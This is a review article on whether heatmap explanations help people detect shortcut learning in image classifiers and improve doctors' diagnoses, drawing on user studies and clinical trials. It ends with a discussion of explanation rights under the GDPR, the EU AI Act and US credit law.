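In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. The median ratings with three heatmap methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that used backgrounds. Most people noticed that the colour was not where they expected, but some still recommended the model.

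The testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, including one whose top layer the researchers had randomised, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. Checking the answers won't expose a shortcut that gives correct answers on all the images a tester has, as the horse tag often did. The researchers caution that people may rely less on the answers in a task where they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

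### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In one task, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

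A tester who suspects the tag can check whether heatmaps highlight it on X-rays that contain it. Without that suspicion, a tester may look only at X-rays that have no tag to highlight. The researchers compared heatmaps for both situations and also checked for false alarms. They used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison | Desired result | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
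|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray: faulty network's heatmap and an ideal map of the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Untagged X-ray: faulty network's heatmap and a sound network's | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Tagged X-ray: sound network's heatmap and an ideal map of the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the image and the network used it. On untagged X-rays, guided backpropagation produced very similar heatmaps for the faulty and sound networks. Plain gradients produced different heatmaps for the two, but that would hardly help a tester who has only one network. Even a tester who noticed a difference could not tell from an untagged hand X-ray that a tag had caused it.

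The researchers conclude that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, based on a different measure, that some post hoc explanations may be able to.

Heatmaps also produced false alarms, often colouring the tag even when the network ignored it. For dog photographs, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.73 to 0.81. This may happen because a printed tag has sharp edges and strong contrast. A tester who already suspects the tag and sees it highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the network relies on it.

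The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These were the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
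| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious than no explanation did, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. The warning didn't lower the rating further. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. In a concept test, software calculates how much the output depends on a concept the tester names, such as the tag, so the tester has to suspect the right concept first.

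### Cues without a location

A heatmap is least useful when the cue is spread across the image. Suppose an X-ray has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a faulty network's pneumonia score is simply 10 times their average brightness. The gradient is then the same for every pixel:

10 / 10,000 = 0.001

A plain gradient heatmap would be one even colour. The heatmap would be correct, but a doctor or developer would probably think it had failed.

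Integrated gradients with a black baseline would be more misleading, because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. A pixel in a hazy patch of lung with brightness 0.8 would get a score of 0.0008, and one in a clear part with brightness 0.2 would get 0.0002. The hazy patch would stand out, as if the network had detected consolidation. Yet brightening an empty corner of the film would raise the pneumonia score just as much as brightening the hazy patch by the same amount.

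Blur is even harder to show because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so no single pixel is blurred. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background, so there was a correct region to highlight. All the heatmap methods still struggled to show that the network relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The concept test also struggled.

Real data contain such cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, they detected differences in sharpness and contrast between images with and without COVID-19. They detected no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had put together. A developer who suspects that a model relies on brightness or sharpness can test this more directly by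 changing that property across the whole image and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Developers choosing between two models

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether heatmaps helped 42 people with some experience of machine learning do two tasks.

In the first task, participants compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One worked as intended, but the other had been trained on mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so it actually detected cars. After studying 32 examples with both models' answers, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a single model's answer.

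Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps. Others saw "oracle" heatmaps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to make the answers as easy as possible to find. In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if a model had detected a train or bus, and some other object if it hadn't. Each kind of heatmap appeared either with the examples alone or with both the examples and the test images.

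| Heatmaps | Correct choice of model | Correct prediction about blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. People who saw the oracle heatmaps throughout the first task were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the highlighting always indicated the right answer.

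People's descriptions of the models suggest that heatmaps can help and distract. With oracle heatmaps, 41.7% mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% without heatmaps. In the blur task, if the model hadn't detected a train or bus in the original image, blurring didn't change its answer. Without heatmaps, 83.3% described this simple pattern, compared with 12.5% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 33.3% with the oracle. One participant who had seen Grad-CAM wrote instead that the model looked for streaks of similar colour.

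These percentages also come from very small groups, but they are consistent with a problem Müller describes in the review of user studies. Interpreting heatmaps takes effort, even for experts who use them while developing a model, and this may leave less attention for the model's answers, which can be more informative.

### Biased face recognition

A biased model can be harder to recognise than one that uses the wrong object, because the fault may lie in what its training data left out. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained one face-recognition model on a balanced set of artificial faces and two biased models on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. They asked 40 people to make 32 comparisons each between LRP heatmaps from pairs of models.

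Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when comparing it with a model whose training images showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. When the other model's training images instead showed light-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose that biased model 58.1% of the time. The second result was statistically significant, but the test treated every choice as independent even though each participant made many. Participants' confidence did not indicate which model was fair.

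The heatmaps may have been faithful and still of little use for this task. A map of one face can show that the eyes mattered, but not that the model had never seen a similar face from the side. To find that out, a developer would have to measure the model's accuracy separately for each skin tone and pose.

### Searching thousands of heatmaps

People who look at heatmaps one at a time also miss patterns that become clear across a whole dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues first looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object in their photographs, then used software to shrink the heatmaps to 20 × 20 grids and group similar ones. For the older classifier's horse pictures, the software found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones.

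The software also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. Nobody had spotted this shortcut when looking at the heatmaps by eye. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the edge. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

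*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps by meaningful parts of the image. This revealed shortcuts that barely affected accuracy, so an ordinary performance test might not have found them.

Software can also help when people can't see the cue. For example, networks can detect a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares heatmaps from three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. The researchers rank the image regions by importance for each model. If the tested model's ranking still resembles the sex model's after they subtract what both share with the balanced model, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut.

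This comparison can distinguish shortcuts in one place from diffuse ones, but averaging over a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore score each image separately and group those with similar patterns. They then mask or weaken regions to see whether the model's performance changes. Both methods require the developer to name the attribute in advance and have data labelled with it, so neither will find a shortcut related to an attribute nobody recorded.

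### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A single suspicious heatmap can be enough to uncover a fault, while any number of normal-looking ones can leave it hidden. The horse tag appeared in about 20% of horse photographs, so a developer who looks at ten random ones has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a cue appears in only 1% of images, the chance of seeing it is about 10%, and the developer would need to look at 230 heatmaps for a 90% chance. Even these figures assume that the heatmap highlights the cue every time and that the developer recognises it as a problem. Both assumptions may fail for a diffuse cue such as brightness. Developers therefore can't conclude from clean heatmaps that a model has no shortcuts.

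A suspicious heatmap doesn't prove that a model is flawed, because heatmaps often coloured a tag that the network ignored. People also tend to generalise from the images they have seen. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) note in *ExSum* that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it does so on any image containing the watermark. To justify that claim, a developer has to add and remove the watermark on many images and compare the effect with that of other edits, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues used.

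This makes heatmaps more useful to developers, who can run such tests, than to most other people who see them. A radiologist who sees colour on a laterality marker usually can't run a test during a working day, but can disregard that result and report it to someone who can.

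## What heatmaps do to doctors' decisions

A doctor can disregard a result that rests on a shortcut only if they notice the odd colouring in the heatmap and realise what it means. Researchers have tested how often doctors do this, and whether heatmaps improve their diagnoses in general. The results are easy to misread because an AI system with a heatmap can change a diagnosis for three reasons.

Suppose a doctor is about to send a patient home when an AI labels the scan "pneumonia" and highlights a patch of it in colour. The AI's answer alone may change the doctor's mind. The location of the patch may lead the doctor to a faint shadow they had missed. Or the patch may give the doctor insight into the model by showing whether it relied on something sensible or irrelevant, which helps them judge how far to trust it.

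A heatmap needs to show accurately what influenced the model's output only if doctors use it to understand the model. If a colleague who had never used the software drew a box around a shadow, the box would help the doctor find the shadow just as well, but the doctor would learn nothing about the model from it.

Researchers can separate the effect of a heatmap from that of the AI's answer by showing some doctors the answer alone and others the answer with a heatmap. It is harder to tell whether the heatmap helps by showing doctors where to look or by helping them understand how the AI reached its answer. The clearest sign of understanding is that doctors reject a wrong answer when the heatmap reveals the fault behind it. When doctors follow wrong advice anyway, researchers call this overreliance or automation bias.

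### Models that used the wrong evidence

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested for insight in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be a cause.

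Participants assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's ratings. A standard model provided the ratings for three of the six, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased provided them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps on the X-rays as well, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it to participants as a pneumonia model. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The researchers meant the fault to be obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected participants to notice it and stop relying on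 the model.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each display.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased models, ratings only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased models with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

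The AI's answer had a large effect. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy with the biased models fell mainly because participants became worse at ruling out conditions that the patients did not have. Anyone who understood the heatmap could have ignored the ratings and returned to the baseline, recovering all 11.3 points. With heatmaps, accuracy recovered by a statistically non-significant 2.3 points (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it worse.

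Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it to catch a fault. Colour on a rib could mean that the model relied on bone, but a clinician might think it roughly marks the lung behind the rib. The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and they were younger than average, with a median age of 34. Other clinicians might understand heatmaps better, and people may take more care in a hospital than in an online survey.

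With the standard model, adding heatmaps increased the effect of the ratings by 1.5 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates with and without heatmaps. Colour over the relevant part of the lung may have helped some participants find the abnormality, but it may also have just persuaded them to accept a rating that happened to be right.

### How persuasion can raise accuracy

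A heatmap that only makes doctors more willing to agree with an AI can still improve their average accuracy. Suppose doctors have to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and accept the AI's answer 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, their accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Now add a heatmap that contains no information but looks convincing, so that doctors accept 90% of the answers:

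0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With the heatmap, the doctors' accuracy rises by eight points, although they have learned nothing about the patient or the model. They also accept 90% of the AI's mistakes, up from 80%. If the AI were right in only 40% of cases, the same heatmap would lower their accuracy from 44% to 42%.

Studies therefore need to include cases where the AI is wrong and report them separately. If heatmaps only made doctors more likely to follow the AI, adding them to Jabbour's biased models would have made doctors' decisions worse. The trial found no sign of this, but it was not precise enough to rule it out.

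### What counts as a positive study

Most studies are much smaller than Jabbour's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, which score parts of the input and usually produce heatmaps. For each outcome, the table covers studies that measured it directly, whatever kind of explanation they tested.

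| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including overreliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The studies had a median of ten participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. (Their three risk categories add up to 52 studies rather than 51, so they may have counted one twice.) At least two of the eight did not measure doctors' diagnoses. One was an opinion survey of 97 clinicians, and the other had 118 participants who were not medical experts. The review's reference list does not include Jabbour's trial, which was larger than any of the 51 studies.

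The 23 positive results for decisions also mix the effect of explanations with the effect of the AI's answer. One comes from *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, in which Jin, Fatehi and colleagues showed 25 MRI scans of brain tumours to 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training. For each scan, the doctors first judged whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade tumour. They could revise their judgement after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap.

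Average accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. Over 25 scans, each doctor averaged about 1.3 more correct grades with the answer, and another 0.2 with the heatmap. Only the improvement from the answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002, compared with p = 0.35 for the heatmap). The review lists this study as positive for accuracy and cites the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although it states elsewhere that the heatmap added no significant improvement.

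The AI graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly (88%). The neurosurgeons changed their minds only when they disagreed with it, so their accuracy moved towards the AI's. To do clearly better than the AI, they would have had to recognise its three mistakes. According to Jin and colleagues, the heatmaps didn't help with this because they gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decisions doctors changed after seeing a heatmap were incorrect.

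Poor faithfulness is a less likely cause, since the researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored best on their faithfulness test. The doctors also rated how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. In the published examples, the heatmap for one correct answer averaged 3.13 and the heatmap for one wrong answer averaged 4.13, so a doctor who trusted the higher-rated heatmap would have trusted the wrong answer.

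The fixed order may have reduced the heatmaps' effect, because the doctors had already committed to an answer twice before seeing one. But Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from a crossover study, in which 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured heatmaps and AI predictions than with the predictions alone.

That orthopaedic study is also the one that found no effect on safety. The four clearly positive or negative results on safety are weaker evidence about ordinary heatmaps than they appear in the table. Both positive studies used other kinds of explanation. One showed similar past cases, and the other gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one negative study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. This overreliance is worrying, but it was the same for every kind of explanation,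 so it does not show that any of them caused it. The other negative study tested how much detail to show, and the location it displayed was not a heatmap of the model's decision.

### Showing doctors where to look

For *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked through five sets of ten images. They had no AI for the first set and only the AI's answer for the second. The third set added a probability for each class, the fourth added the tumour's estimated location, and the fifth showed that location at low and high confidence.

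One network outlined the tumour, and another classified the image. The clinicians could therefore use the outline to see where the software placed the tumour, but they learned little from it about why the other network classified the image as malignant.

Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate when the AI showed a location as well as its answer than when it gave the answer alone, and that clinicians found the more detailed displays harder to understand. But everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could also explain the lower accuracy. The AI was right 81% of the time, and when it was wrong, the location it showed could have misled doctors who looked there.

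A larger experiment found that marked images helped some doctors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, some of which also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. With arrows, accuracy rose by a statistically significant 5.66% among doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The 3.41% rise among radiologists was not statistically significant. Radiologists may have had less to gain because they were already very accurate, though the arrows seemed to help them with the hardest case.

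This is good evidence that marking the location of a finding can matter, particularly for doctors who have to read X-rays at night without a radiologist. But the study didn't use a model, so it isn't evidence that the marks help doctors understand one. A senior radiologist wrote the advice and placed the arrows, and the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert.

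The advice was also always correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if it agreed with the advice. The arrows would have raised the accuracy score whether they helped doctors see the abnormality or only made them more inclined to agree. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers expect that they would have done the same here if some of the advice had been wrong.

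In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, to look for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants worked first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's answer and its percentage confidence. Showing the heatmap before the answer reverses the usual order and makes it easier to see what the heatmap does on its own. The researchers deliberately used an AI that performed poorly on these images and was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

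| Examinations | Unaided accuracy (%) | After the heatmap (%) | After the AI's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Abnormality present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| No abnormality | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

When the AI was right, its heatmap alone did not change average accuracy, while its answer raised it by 13.4 points. When there was an abnormality to find, the heatmap made people less accurate, and this fall was statistically significant in an analysis that gave students and qualified radiographers equal weight. Students' accuracy fell the most, from 63.3% to 50.7% on these examinations, and they also changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers.

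In the same study, qualified radiographers' accuracy on abnormal examinations fell from 68.4% to 64.5% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 84.8% after they saw the AI's answer. Comparing only the first and last figures gives a gain of 16.4 points and hides the drop after the heatmap.

Part of that rise may be due to extra images rather than the AI, because participants judged single images in the first two stages and whole examinations of two or more images in the last. Many also took part on a phone, which may partly explain why unaided accuracy was so low. The experiment is still useful because it tested the effect of showing the location without the answer and found no general benefit.

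Doctors who reject a heatmap may be judging whether it highlights the right place on the scan, not whether it shows what the model relied on. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of prostate MRI in which ten radiologists rated all the attribution methods poorly, mainly because the highlighted locations were inaccurate. If a model had relied on the wrong part of the scan, a faithful heatmap would have received the same poor rating, although it would have given the radiologists a good reason to distrust the model.

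### A COVID-19 tool in the emergency department

Few researchers have tested heatmaps with real patients. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI tool introduced in two emergency departments in California during the first wave of the pandemic. Doctors could open a coloured version of a patient's chest X-ray alongside the original. Ud Din and colleagues write that the doctors "did not alter their diagnoses", and contrast this real-world study with the more favourable experiments.

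The original report doesn't support this. Doctors completed 202 surveys about individual X-rays, and in 41 of them (20%) they said that the tool had contributed to their decisions. These were the decisions it affected, and doctors could choose more than one:

| Decision | Surveys |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
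| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The tool affected the final diagnosis in only 3% of all surveys. Several doctors said they had ordered COVID-19 tests because of it, and some of those tests came back positive. Others said it had drawn their attention to faint consolidation they had missed.

The study by Carlile and colleagues can't show whether the tool improved care, because it had no comparison group and did not record diagnoses before and after the doctors used the tool. Only 45 doctors completed the surveys, which were voluntary, so enthusiasts or critics may have been more likely to respond.

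The study also can't show what an explanation does, because the coloured overlay was the AI's answer. The review describes it as a Grad-CAM heatmap, but it was the network's own output, an estimate of the probability of consolidation at every pixel. When the overlay led a doctor to a missed patch of consolidation, nothing on the screen explained why the network gave that patch a high probability.

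### Wrong answers that look convincing

Doctors have relied too much on AI even when shown several kinds of explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Across all types, about half trusted the false diagnoses. Physicians made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. They did best with a box around the finding and a written report, but 32% of their diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false.

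The box may have worked better because it marked the location more clearly or because a report came with it. Some of the difference may also come from the particular images, since each display was tested with only one correct and one incorrect case.

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues discuss a mammography experiment in which 92 radiologists each made 30 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical information made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues excluded the experiment from the 51 studies they reviewed because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Hand-made heatmaps can't give insight into a real model, but the result suggests that adding a heatmap doesn't by itself make radiologists more critical of AI suggestions.

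One possible reason is that unsafe advice doesn't prompt doctors to examine the explanation more closely. An eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, though they may still have learned something from the explanations.

Doctors may also believe they have understood an explanation when they haven't. Researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated how well they understood it. This weakens the review's many positive results on understanding, which often come from clinicians' own ratings. A doctor who wrongly believes that a heatmap has confirmed the AI's reasoning has less incentive to look for other evidence.

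### Studies that found a benefit

Several small studies report that doctors diagnosed more accurately when they had explanations. Ud Din and colleagues list two such before-and-after studies, one with nine clinicians and the other with four, and rate both at high risk of bias. In a group of four, one doctor who improves by 20 points raises the average by five. A study of narrowed neck arteries also found a significant improvement, and it is more persuasive because it took place in a clinical setting at three centres. But if a study compares doctors working alone with doctors who have both an AI and its explanations, it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI.

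The design of the heatmap can also matter. In another study in the review, 16 clinicians were more accurate with heatmaps based on a network's lower-level features, shown in traditional colours, than with heatmaps based on higher-level features. So a disappointing result with one heatmap doesn't show that every heatmap would fail.

Some reported improvements are in the model's accuracy rather than in doctors' decisions. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, write that explainable AI "significantly enhances the outcomes" by bringing in feedback from radiologists. The 99% accuracy they report is the model's accuracy on test images. Better detection by the software may well be valuable, but it doesn't show that a radiologist would diagnose more accurately after seeing an explanation.

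The dermatology studies provide a better comparison because they measured doctors' accuracy with the AI's answer alone and then with explanations added. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the AI's answer made clinicians more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further, though they agreed with the AI more often. Clinicians with the most experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin with a magnifying instrument, gained most from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy had done best with the answer alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

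A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), was more favourable. Dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw an explanation with the AI's answer than when they saw the answer alone. In one of the study's two parts, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the disease, rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. The gain was unrelated to experience among 61 dermatologists, so the pattern in the earlier study may have been due to chance or to differences between the groups.

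This is the best evidence here that an explanation can add something to a real AI's answer. But the researchers designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's, so the result may not apply to ordinary heatmaps. The average also doesn't show whether the explanations helped dermatologists notice a feature they had overlooked, led them to accept a good classifier's answer, or helped them reject its mistakes. Separate results for the cases the AI got wrong would show whether dermatologists had learned enough from the explanations to overrule it.

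## What the law requires an explanation to provide

An explanation that does little to improve a doctor's accuracy could still meet a legal duty, because the law often requires explanations for a different purpose. Someone refused a loan may need one to find a mistake in the lender's records or to dispute the refusal. Whether a heatmap or attention map is enough depends on what each rule is meant to help the person do.

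### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, referred to as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy.

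The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received meaningful information. The company provided nothing further, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough.

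CK went back to court, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also list scores it had produced with the same formula over the surrounding 12 months, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice recognised a "genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

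The Court in effect required an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not explain why CK was refused. The formula would have been faithful but of no use to most customers. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not make this the only acceptable form.

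A separate part of the same GDPR article also let CK check the data. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. Disclosure to an authority could matter for heatmaps, because an authority with access to the model could have a heatmap's faithfulness tested, which a customer can't do.

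One of the GDPR's recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, calls for clear and plain language "and, additionally, where appropriate, visualisation". A picture can therefore accompany an explanation in words, but it is unlikely to replace one. If a lender's transformer processes an applicant's bank statements and the attention map is brightest on a rent payment, the map doesn't show whether the rent counted for or against the applicant, or whether it affected the result at all. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the aim as understanding which personal data the company used and how it used them, and even a faithful heatmap would mostly show which data were used.

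The right mainly covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can't always avoid it by splitting the work with another company. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. But if a radiologist examines an X-ray, considers the AI's output and reaches a diagnosis, that diagnosis would normally fall outside the rule, so the patient could not use the right to demand an explanation of the software's output.

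### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations, and any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the system.

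A heatmap could contribute to both, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools that overseers may use. But the article concerns what overseers can do. If radiologists accept as many wrong answers with the heatmap as without it, the heatmap has not helped them override the system, even if it accurately shows what influenced the system's output.

Neither article applied in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

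Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision was not solely automated.

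A heatmap alone would not be enough here either, because it concerns the model's output, while the applicant is entitled to learn what the bank did with that output, for example whether a loan officer could overrule it and what else the officer considered. Article 86 gives no right to a patient whose X-ray went through software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such software is not on the Annex III list.

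The Omnibus kept Article 86's original starting date of 2 August 2026, so the article is formally in force, but its practical effect is less certain. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, these rules would make Article 86 of little use to a borrower refused a loan in December 2026. The GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

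### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a narrower but clearer duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes that citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

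The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". The CFPB considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

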